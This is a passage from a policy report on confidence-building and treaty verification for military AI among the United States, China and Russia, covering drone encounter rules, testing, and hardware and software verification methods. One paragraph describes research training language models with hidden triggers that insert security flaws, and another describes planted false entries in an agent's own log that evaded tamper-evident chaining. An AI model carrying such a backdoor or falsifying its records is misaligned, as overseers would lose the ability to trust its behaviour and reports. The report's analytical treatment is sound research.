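1. Each boat broadcasts that it is a naval vessel with nobody aboard. Both turn right, as the ordinary collision rules require when two powered vessels meet head-on.
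2. The American boat loses its satellite link. It stops and shows the signal for lost control.
3. The Chinese boat's software recognises the signal and stops a kilometre away. Its operator informs the American navy.
4. The current carries the American boat towards the Chinese one at one knot. It would take about half an hour to cover the kilometre, and the Chinese software backs away. The boat cannot fire, because no operator has approved it.
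5. Five hours later an American ship collects its boat, which has drifted about 9 kilometres.
6. Both navies keep their recordings, and at the next annual meeting the Americans explain why the boat lost contact.

Without the rules, step 4 is the dangerous one, since the Chinese software might read the drift as an attack.

The agreement could still fail in this encounter. A navy might fake the lost-control signal so that a spying boat could drift past a naval base, although doing so often would create a pattern that its rival could raise at the review. A Chinese commander might break the rule to take the American boat's sonar, and might say that the boat had no right to survey there. Shugart also mentions that a rival might provoke a drone to learn how it is programmed to react.

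Rules last longest when a side that breaks them hurts itself. As a warning, Horowitz and Scharre cite the First World War, when the law of naval warfare required submarines to surface before stopping merchant ships. Surfacing exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. An autonomous-incidents agreement would be under the same strain in a war or a severe crisis. Shugart proposes letting either side openly suspend most of the rules, which would at least warn the other that they no longer applied.

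Some American officers have seen no need for another agreement. According to Pedrozo (2012), in *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea*, a former chief of the US Navy was asked about an incidents agreement with China and answered, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road". That is a fair point about navigation, and Shugart too thinks the measures most likely to succeed would build on existing rules. But the collision rules do not cover who may keep a drifting drone or when shooting is allowed. On the Chinese side, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, argued in 2020 for confidence-building measures on military AI and used the 1972 agreement as an example.

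No government has adopted the proposal. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether it was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that a participant in the resulting workshop guessed the workshop had spent more hours on such measures for unmanned systems than everyone had before it.

### What militaries could share about testing

Encounter rules are useless if the software does not follow them, and a navy can find that out only by testing. The Political Declaration already commits its supporters to test military AI throughout its life, but each military decides how. Rivals could compare methods without exchanging code or results, as in these invented examples:

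| What they share | Example | What they keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | A boat must stop safely if it loses contact | How it navigates |
| Procedures | Testers jam the link at night, in rough seas and near fishing boats | The boat's scores |
| Categories of failure | Software mistook glare on the water for another vessel | Which system failed, and how often |
| Lessons from exercises | Operators missed alarms when each of them supervised ten boats | How the boats would fight |

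Horowitz and Scharre see a precedent in how the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other countries to conduct strict reviews but does not show them its own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, commenting on Sisson's model, lists AI safety principles and best practices among the less sensitive subjects on which the United States and China could cooperate.

A shared procedure could also specify how much testing is enough. A boat that collides in 1% of encounters has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 test encounters without a collision. So a navy that sees 300 collision-free encounters can be roughly 95% confident that the boat's collision rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the navy would need about 30,000 collision-free encounters, most of them in simulation.

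That figure means little if the tests do not resemble real encounters. Each navy could help the other by sharing how its own boats behave when they meet a foreign vessel, which the other needs to know for its simulations. Two systems can each pass every test and still behave absurdly together. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a book about flies above $23 million on Amazon, a case that Horowitz and Scharre cite. One program priced its copy slightly below its competitor's and the other set its price about 27% above, so every round raised both prices. At sea, a drone programmed to stay at least a kilometre from foreign vessels could meet one programmed to follow intruders at 800 metres. If both followed their instructions, they might race into somebody's territorial waters.

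Shared standards would mainly reduce the accidents that better testing can prevent. They might also make a military less afraid that a rival is skipping tests to get its weapons into service first, and so less tempted to skip its own. Knowing the common types of failure would help an officer recognise one in a foreign drone. But having a standard does not guarantee good practice, as the American audit of Pentagon AI projects showed.

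Testing would not stop a fighter pilot from deliberately hitting a drone. It would not make a system that reliably finds nuclear missiles less threatening, and might make it more threatening. A standard for unmanned boats would not have prevented the chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship either.

### Safety locks and the problem of helping a rival

Better testing could give China or Russia weapons that work better against American forces. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge this risk and say governments would have to weigh it against the danger of a rival's AI going wrong. The United States has faced a similar choice over permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.

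In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do something similar. He explained the idea but kept the design secret. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own, although it is unclear how much the American example influenced that decision.

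Later cases went differently:

- **France:** In the 1970s American scientists secretly advised the French nuclear programme, including on the safety of its warheads. They reportedly listened to French ideas and said when one was wrong, so as not to hand over designs.
- **China:** In the 1990s China asked for help with locks. The Clinton administration reportedly refused because the technology could reveal too much about American warheads. American and Chinese laboratories did work together on guarding nuclear material, but that ended after a congressional inquiry accused China of stealing weapons secrets.
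- **Pakistan:** After the attacks of September 2001, the United States paid for training and equipment to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons. According to press reports it withheld the locks themselves, and Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Pakistan says that it developed its own.

The Americans worried mostly about what the design would reveal, since a lock does not make a warhead more powerful or accurate. A lock can still help a military, because commanders may be more willing to send weapons into the field if nobody there can use them without permission.

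Making military AI safer often makes it better at fighting too. Software that can tell a fishing boat from a warship will kill fewer fishermen, but it will also sink more warships. The United States would have good reason not to help China develop it, even if doing so made accidents less likely. Other safety features are more like the locks. An unmanned boat that stops when it loses contact, signals that it is out of control and keeps a record nobody can alter is less likely to start a crisis, but hardly any better at winning a battle. Rivals can therefore share methods for testing these features first, and McNaughton's speech suggests that they could begin by describing the features in public.

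## Why limits on military AI are hard to verify

Rivals can share a test for an unmanned boat without knowing whether the other side ever runs it, but if they agreed to limit military AI, each government would want evidence that the others were complying. Baker (2023) warns in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the difficulty of getting this evidence could prevent an agreement even if the governments settled on the rules.

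Washington and Moscow could check limits on nuclear missiles because the missiles were large, few enough to count, and slow to build. A silo takes months to build and does not move, so a satellite has many chances to photograph it.

### How New START made missiles countable

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until February 2026, combined several kinds of evidence:

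1. Each side gave the other regular data on its forces, including the location of each deployed missile and the number of warheads on it. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying number, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.
2. Each side reported changes. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory, so that American satellites could look for it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains.
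3. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment that the other used for monitoring.
4. Inspectors could make ten visits a year to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).
5. The two sides exchanged technical data from up to five missile test flights a year.

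At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A missile with more warheads than the data listed, or with the wrong number painted on it, would be evidence of a violation.

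Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2023, as FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) notes. The United States could still observe the silos by satellite, but Russia no longer told it how many warheads each missile carried.

These rules never guaranteed that every violation would be detected. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Ten hidden warheads would have violated New START but would hardly have mattered to a country with more than 1,500 of its own.

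### What inspectors would have to find

Suppose the three powers banned drones that attack people without an operator's approval. A drone that waits for approval and one that does not can have the same body, camera, computer and radio, and differ only in a software setting.

Inspectors faced a milder version of this problem under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The complete missiles differed physically, so inspectors had something to measure, but two drones with different software may be physically identical.

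#### Software that changes after the visit

Inspectors could connect a computer to each drone and examine its software. If 20 of a country's 200 drones carry banned software and inspectors examine 10 at random, the chance that they find at least one is about 66%. The calculation multiplies the chances that each drone in turn is innocent and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 0.66

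| Drones with banned software | Drones examined | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 20 | 89% |
| 20 | 27 | 95% |
| 2 | 10 | 10% |
| 20, but inspectors recognise the software only half the time | 10 | 40% |

A 66% chance of catching a violation on each visit would be quite good for missiles, because a cheater who left the violation in place would have only about a 4% chance of going undetected through three visits. With drones, the country could remove the software when the inspectors landed and restore it after they left. Eighteen visits a year would then find nothing, however many drones the inspectors examined.

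Even an accurate inspection can soon be out of date, because a military can send new software to thousands of drones overnight. Russia, by contrast, would have needed many months to load extra warheads onto a large part of its missile force. If a country broke a limit on military AI the day after an inspection, its rivals might have no time to respond.

#### Shared chips, data and staff

An engineer who teaches cars to recognise pedestrians could also teach drones to recognise soldiers. The same pictures of ships can train a program that tracks cargo or one that selects targets, and the same chips can run both. American defence companies also work with civilian AI developers, and Help Net Security lists Anduril's partnership with OpenAI, Palantir's with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin's with Meta. To inspect every place where the United States develops military AI, inspectors would have to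 visit companies whose products the public uses every day.

Data centres are large and visible, but Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the military. An inspector who checked how a country was using the cluster could also learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis and which facilities support its security services.

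#### Code that does not reveal behaviour

An inspector with a complete copy of a drone's software might still not know what the drone would do. In an ordinary program, an engineer writes a rule such as "fire only after approval", and another engineer can find it in the code. A modern AI model consists mostly of millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can reliably work out its behaviour from them.

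The inspector could test the model instead, but no test covers every situation, and the other side could train the model to pass. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A military could similarly train a drone to stop waiting for approval when it receives a particular signal.

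Some safeguards are easier to examine. If a physical switch cut power to the weapon until an operator approved firing, inspectors could check the wiring without understanding the model. That would help with a drone's gun, but not with a program that advises a commander on which buildings to bomb.

#### A human role that depends on orders

An inspector can see that a screen has an "approve" button but cannot see whether the officer using it has the time and freedom to refuse.

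A military could show inspectors an exercise in which officers spend five minutes on each target, then give them 20 seconds in wartime. It would only have to change the orders, not the software. Records of past attacks would be better evidence, because they could show how long officers took and how often they rejected the computer's advice. But an enemy could also learn from them how fast the force can strike and which targets it finds difficult.

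### The choice between detecting too little and revealing too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why rivals so often build weapons when both could save money by agreeing not to. They argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a government could let inspectors in and prove that it was complying. It may refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy attack.

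In a mathematical model, one state decides whether to arm, and the other decides whether to accept a deal or respond by arming or attacking. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country gains 6 if its cheating goes unnoticed and loses 4 if its rival detects it. At a 60% chance of detection, the expected gain (6 × 0.4) equals the expected loss (4 × 0.6), so inspections must detect cheating more than 60% of the time to deter it. Suppose also that the deal is worth 5 to the rival, which will break it if inspections expose secrets worth more than 5. The two conditions conflict if inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also expose secrets worth more than 5.

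| Access | Missiles: chance of detection | Missiles: value of secrets exposed | AI: chance of detection | AI: value of secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 70% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Visits to bases | 90% | 2 | 30% | 3 |
| Full technical access | 95% | 8 | 80% | 8 |

Satellites or inspection visits would be enough to verify a deal on missiles, but they detect too little to verify limits on military AI. Giving inspectors full access to the AI systems would reveal too much sensitive military information.

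In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always find a deal that both preferred, however tempting cheating was. They could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile, without trusting each other. This explains the interest in technical checks that would confirm compliance and disclose nothing else.

#### Which technologies are hardest to limit

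In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why this conflict is worse for some technologies than for others, and they focus on two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how factories produce it, where forces deploy it and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When the uses are harder to tell apart, inspectors need more access.

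The second factor is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. High integration makes giving inspectors access more dangerous. Inspectors at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and commercial products, whereas a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks.

The researchers studied 24 military technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases:

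| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few technical obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and tanks. States often reached agreements, but avoided or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear fuel production. Agreements were sometimes possible, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

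They call the bottom right group the "dead zone". Its one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had an inspection system. They expect military AI to belong there and consider the obstacles to limiting it insurmountable.

Colin Kahl, in his comment on Sisson's crisis model, says that AI has a "double-distinguishability problem". Software with military uses, such as a hacking tool, may be on both civilian and military networks. Observers also cannot easily tell a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Even if every civilian copy of a program were seized, inspectors would still have to work out which weapons contained it.

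### How well the historical cases fit AI

Negotiations over anti-satellite weapons are probably the closest parallel to negotiations over military AI. The United States and the Soviet Union held talks in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and all of them failed. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it. The Soviet Union wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian and refused to limit. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections might help but would reveal too much about American satellites. An AI agent that finds weaknesses in computer networks raises the same difficulty as the repair spacecraft, because its owner may use it to repair the networks or to attack them.

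Coe and Vaynman's study of Iraq shows how a state can appear to be hiding weapons it doesn't have. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. It had reason to fear that inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein, because the office that had concealed the weapons also protected him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. China could likewise refuse to open a military data centre to protect other secrets there, and American officials could take the refusal as a sign that it was violating limits on military AI.

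The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 are a poor guide to verifying limits on military AI. They limited battleships, which took years to build in the open, so ordinary spying was enough to check them. Governments could not agree on limits for aircraft in the same period, partly because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Britain also resisted inspections that would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

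The INF Treaty is more encouraging. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one missile factory that could identify the banned missile without revealing the design of others. No equivalent sensor exists for AI, but the treaty shows that a better inspection procedure can sometimes save a deal that looked impossible.

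The two papers, both co-written by Vaynman, disagree about why the superpowers had agreed by 1972 to limit missiles, after a proposed freeze failed in the 1960s. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* credits better satellites. *Dual Use Deception* argues that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because missiles now sat in underground silos while space rockets still used open launch pads. Better monitoring tools might also make it possible to limit military AI if satellites made the difference, but if the change in missiles did, governments might have to wait until military AI looks different from civilian AI, which may never happen.

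Vaynman and Volpe's results also may not fully apply to military AI. They excluded technologies, such as electricity, that serve only as components or that improve other weapons. Much military AI is of this kind, so none of their 29 cases tests it directly. They say most of the excluded technologies would have fallen into the dead zone and that no agreements limit them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting such technologies, which may not be true of AI that could start a nuclear war.

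Lamberth and Scharre (2023) are less pessimistic. They consider a complete ban on military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit some uses if they specified which ones and could check compliance. Nuclear safeguards offer some support for this narrower approach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed countries to produce nuclear fuel and had inspectors check that none of it went into weapons. But nuclear plants are few and isolated, which made those inspections easier to accept.

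#### How much evidence is enough

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban all nuclear tests in 1963 partly because Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley notes that the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Governments could likewise limit only the military uses of AI that they can observe, though that might leave out the most dangerous ones.

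Rival states may also accept more doubt about compliance at some times than at others. In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to turn an informal understanding into a lightly monitored agreement.

Better technology will not necessarily make verification easier. Daley warns that AI could help inspectors detect violations but also help them extract secrets from the same data. A government that feared this would release less data. Its rival would then be less sure that the government was complying, and would demand more access.

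### The 2015 cyber understanding

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour when they cannot verify limits on the technology. The United States and China tried this for hacking in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying on each other's governments or armed forces. The understanding provided for talks between ministers and a hotline on cybercrime, but not for inspections.

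Each country could look for evidence of violations on its own networks. Observers nevertheless reached different conclusions:

- **October 2015:** CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported attempts by hackers linked to the Chinese government to break into seven American technology and drug companies. The first came the day after the announcement.
- **June 2016:** FireEye, another American security company, reported a steep fall in successful break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China, from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. The decline had begun in mid-2014.
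- **November 2018:** Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone "well beyond the bounds" of the understanding. A month later the United States charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against companies. China denied the accusations.

These findings do not necessarily conflict. China could have reduced its hacking without stopping it, then increased it again as relations with the Trump administration worsened. It is harder to establish whether the understanding caused the fall. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies, and in 2015 it was threatening sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit.

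The fall may also have been smaller than it looked. Some work apparently moved from the military to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were better at avoiding detection. As a hypothetical example, if FireEye detected 60% of break-ins in 2013 but only 20% in 2016, its figures would mean that the true number fell from 100 a month to 50, a 50% drop, while the company's count fell by more than 80%.

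In 2015, the United States and China agreed not to steal intellectual property through hacking to give their companies a commercial advantage. Violations were hard to establish because they depended on the purpose of the theft. A hacker who copied the design of a jet engine might be helping the Chinese air force, which the agreement did not prohibit, or a Chinese manufacturer, which it did. The victim could see which files the hacker took but often not who later used them. Violations of a rule against using AI for "destabilising" purposes would be hard to establish for the same reason.

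American sceptics expect China to cheat on AI limits too. A July 2026 article from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to break the rules while American law makes the United States follow them. China's poor record on the 2015 understanding on hacking, which CNAS also noted, is a good reason not to rely on an unverified promise to give up an important weapon. It is weaker evidence that China planned to cheat from the start, since the hacking seems to have fallen for a time, whatever the cause.

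A country that has been hacked can examine its own computers without access to its rival's. Similarly, a navy could record a foreign drone coming closer than the rules allowed, but it could not determine whether an officer had approved the approach.

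## Methods proposed for checking compliance

A government needs evidence from inside the other side's forces to learn who or what decided that a foreign drone should approach. Researchers have proposed ways to get some of that evidence, and ways to monitor the computers that train large AI models. Many of these methods are still only proposals.

Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) contains an early set of proposals for checking whether AI can fire a drone's weapons without inspectors having to read all of the drone's software. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that governments limit only specific uses of military AI. If governments do this, negotiators should choose each limit partly by what evidence of compliance they could get.

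### Evidence from outside the system

#### Visible features

Governments can sometimes replace a limit on software with a limit on something they can see. They could ban all armed drones under, say, 10 kilograms instead of only those that choose their own targets, so that inspectors would not need to examine a drone's software. Limits on payload could work in the same way, since an unmanned boat with no room for a weapon could attack only by ramming.

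To verify a limit on numbers, each side would declare its drones and their bases, give every drone a serial number, and let the other side check the list using satellite images and occasional visits. New START used a similar method for missiles. The method would suit large unmanned aircraft and ships, which need runways or docks. But an army can keep thousands of small drones in an ordinary warehouse, or fit explosives to shop-bought drones. A ban on small armed drones would also cover the remotely piloted drones that both Russia and Ukraine depend on, so neither is likely to accept it while they are at war.

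Limits on where drones may go are easier to check. If the United States and China agreed to keep armed unmanned vessels at least 50 kilometres from each other's submarine bases, each could watch its own coast with radar and patrol aircraft. Neither would need inspectors, though either might miss a vessel that travels underwater.

#### Exercises and real encounters

The Vienna Document, the European agreement on military transparency, requires members to invite foreign observers to exercises with at least 13,000 troops. A similar rule could cover large drone exercises. The host would announce the exercise, and foreign officers would track the drones by radar and note whether they kept their distance and stopped when the host cut their control links. This could provide evidence of compliance with encounter rules and safety standards, but the observers would not know whether the drones kept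 the same software after the exercise.

Ordinary operations provide better evidence of compliance with encounter rules than observed tests do, because every meeting at sea is in effect an unannounced test. Navies already have the cameras and radars needed to record these meetings. If a country behaved well in front of observers and badly everywhere else, its rival would have many recordings of the bad behaviour.

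#### Satellites and human sources

Governments can check compliance using satellites and intercepted signals without asking permission. Images can reveal a large new data centre or missile launchers leaving a base, but not whether an officer approves each strike. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop, cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which members agree to let one another take a closer look by flying observation aircraft over their territory. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined.

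People can report on orders and software that cameras cannot record. A secret programme to automate nuclear retaliation would need engineers, officers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. If 200 people knew about it and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%. A small change to a drone's software might involve even fewer people.

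*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as comparatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers also face high personal risk. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Informants can also lie, as an Iraqi defector known as Curveball did when he claimed that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories. The United States cited these laboratories in 2003 as a reason to invade Iraq.

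### Evidence from inside the system

#### Inspecting only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt's main idea is to divide a drone into parts that inspectors may examine, which he calls verification zones, and parts that stay closed. To check that a drone cannot attack without human approval, the inspectors would:

1. Agree with the owner on which parts control the release of weapons, and open only those.
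2. Assume that every closed part, such as navigation or the operating system, contains AI.
3. Look for AI in the open parts.
4. Trace which other parts can send commands to the weapon.

The drone passes if the command to fire can come only from an operator, through parts open to inspection. If a closed part can send the command, inspectors cannot confirm that a human is in control. A small program between a navigation AI and the weapon could let the AI send a target's coordinates but block any command to fire. Inspectors could read that program more easily than the drone's whole code.

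Mittelsteadt presents this as a starting point for engineers. He accepts that the parts of existing drones are probably too interconnected to separate, so militaries would have to build the separation into new models. He also accepts that opening any part may help hackers. Another weakness is that a drone would pass even if a computer at the ground station, instead of the operator, sent the approvals.

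Inspectors could instead look for the specialised chips that run AI quickly. This would reveal less about the drone's design, but Mittelsteadt recommends it only as a first check, because a small drone may be able to run AI on an ordinary processor. Many cheap phone processors also now include circuits for AI, so finding them would prove little.

#### Detecting later changes

After an inspection, the inspectors could calculate a hash of the approved software, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the code. Nobody can reconstruct the code from the hash. On a later visit, they would calculate the hash again and compare the two. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the drone that regularly calculates the hash and broadcasts it.

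Hashing is a mature technique that banks and software companies use every day. It is poorly suited to a drone that receives new software every few weeks, because a harmless update changes the hash just as a forbidden one does. Inspectors would also need to be sure they were hashing the software the drone actually runs.

A sensor could measure the faint radio emissions of the drone's processor and raise an alarm when the pattern changes, without reading the code. Mittelsteadt cites Pentagon-funded research in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. Nobody has shown that the method works on a military drone, where ageing chips, power lines and radar jamming could all disturb the pattern.

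#### Logs of human approval

Developers of civilian AI agents are working on the kind of record that could show whether officers really control their weapons. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a design that records who gave an approval, what authority they had, what information they saw, when they decided and what they changed.

Tamper-evident logging software adds to each entry a hash of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored after it. A military could give its rival the latest hash every day while keeping the log itself secret. After an incident, it could reveal the relevant entries, and the rival could check that nobody had rewritten them.

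The chain does not reveal events that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log kept by an AI agent's own software. The chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. For this reason *Hearsay* (2026), which assesses the software that runs AI agents, counts a log as independently checkable only if outsiders can compare it with something the system did not write.

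A military could compare its log of approved launches with its ammunition stocks. If 40 missiles have left storage and the log contains 38 approved launches, the military has to account for the other two. Even so, the log would be better for proving violations than compliance, because one authentic record of an unapproved attack establishes a violation, while records of approved attacks don't rule out others that are missing from the log.

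An accurate log can also document a bad procedure. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for recording what civilian AI agents do, warns that a company may accurately document a control that it designed badly. Similarly, if an officer approved everything the computer recommended, the log would still be accurate. The software for such logs is available, but the three powers have not agreed to show one another their military logs.

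#### Demonstrations and visits

A host country could demonstrate a safeguard to foreign officers without letting them inspect the system's internals. It might cut the link to an unmanned boat to show that the boat stops, or refuse a request to fire to show that the weapon does not fire. The demonstration would be stronger evidence if the visitors chose the boat and the moment. Mittelsteadt mentions control demonstrations but does not develop the idea. Such demonstrations could support shared testing standards, but only for the software installed that day.

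Visitors could also inspect procedures, for instance by reading training manuals and duty rosters or questioning operators separately. The United States and Russia set a partial precedent with missile warning. Around New Year 2000, when both feared that computers would mishandle the date, Russian officers sat with American ones at an air base in Colorado and watched shared warning data. If a false alarm had appeared, they could have discussed it immediately. The visit showed that rivals can open a small part of a warning system for a limited purpose, although it did not give the Russians access to the American software or launch procedures.

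#### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A military could use one to show that a decision came from a program it had already tested:

1. The military gives its rival a hash of the approved program.
2. When the program runs, a computer produces a mathematical proof that this program, given a certain input, produced a certain output.
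3. The rival checks the proof without seeing the program. The military can keep the input secret too.

A mathematical proof of which version of a program ran would help with shared testing standards, because the rival could confirm that the tested version was the one in use. The mathematics works, but producing a proof is slow. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo needed about 13 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. A drone could act first and produce the proof later, so speed need not rule the method out. The harder problem is that the proof covers only the calculation. It would not show that the camera image was genuine, that the program was safe, or that no other program was controlling the weapon.

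Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell two types of Soviet missile apart by measuring neutrons. But Fujimoto and Benz point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that research into the inner workings of AI models does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### Evidence from computing hardware

Training one of the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. These chips are physical objects, and few companies can make them, so much recent research on verification concentrates on them. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed the scheme on which much of this work builds. As Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes it:

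1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model during training and calculates a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data.
3. Inspectors pick some of the chips and compare their hashes with the developer's record.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats parts of the training to see whether it produces the same snapshots.

Such a scheme could check compliance with a rule that states must declare training runs above a certain size, or it could test the resulting models for dangerous abilities. According to Ansari, this kind of proof still needs research.

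#### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues break the task into four questions. Did the declared work happen as claimed? Does the resulting model have the required properties? Were the known data centres also doing undeclared work? Are there hidden data centres? They then describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers, so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others:

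| Layer | What it provides | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Some are in commercial use, but serious security problems remain |
| Taps on network cables | A check on the data that chips exchange | Needs development |
| Sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of how much computing took place | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready, with uncertain results |
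| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Ready, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Secretly collected evidence | Already in use, with uncertain results |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent design for a tap. A device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the other country. The operator would store the traffic itself. Later the other country would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the other country.

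If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its traffic records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, whatever the size of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, but they have published only a design, not test results. The device would need guards or cameras to make sure that no hidden cable or radio bypassed it. It would stop a cheat from sending out the results of a secret calculation, but not from doing the calculation.

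Power meters and similar sensors have had some practical success in detecting AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised it with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the data came from cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the training.

#### Finding the chips

The verification layers work best at sites inspectors know about. Baker found that early nuclear safeguards, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but that other countries discovered the weapons programmes, or the states running them gave them up, before any produced a bomb.

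A registry could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term because few factories make advanced chips. A chip could also help prove its location by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. By one estimate, such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

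Chips sold before a registry began would still have to be found. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but has located the data centres of only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre could be before others would fail to find it, measuring size in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100:

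| Chips | Power needed | What an observer would see | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container | Infeasible |

These results rest largely on one public analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also depend on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

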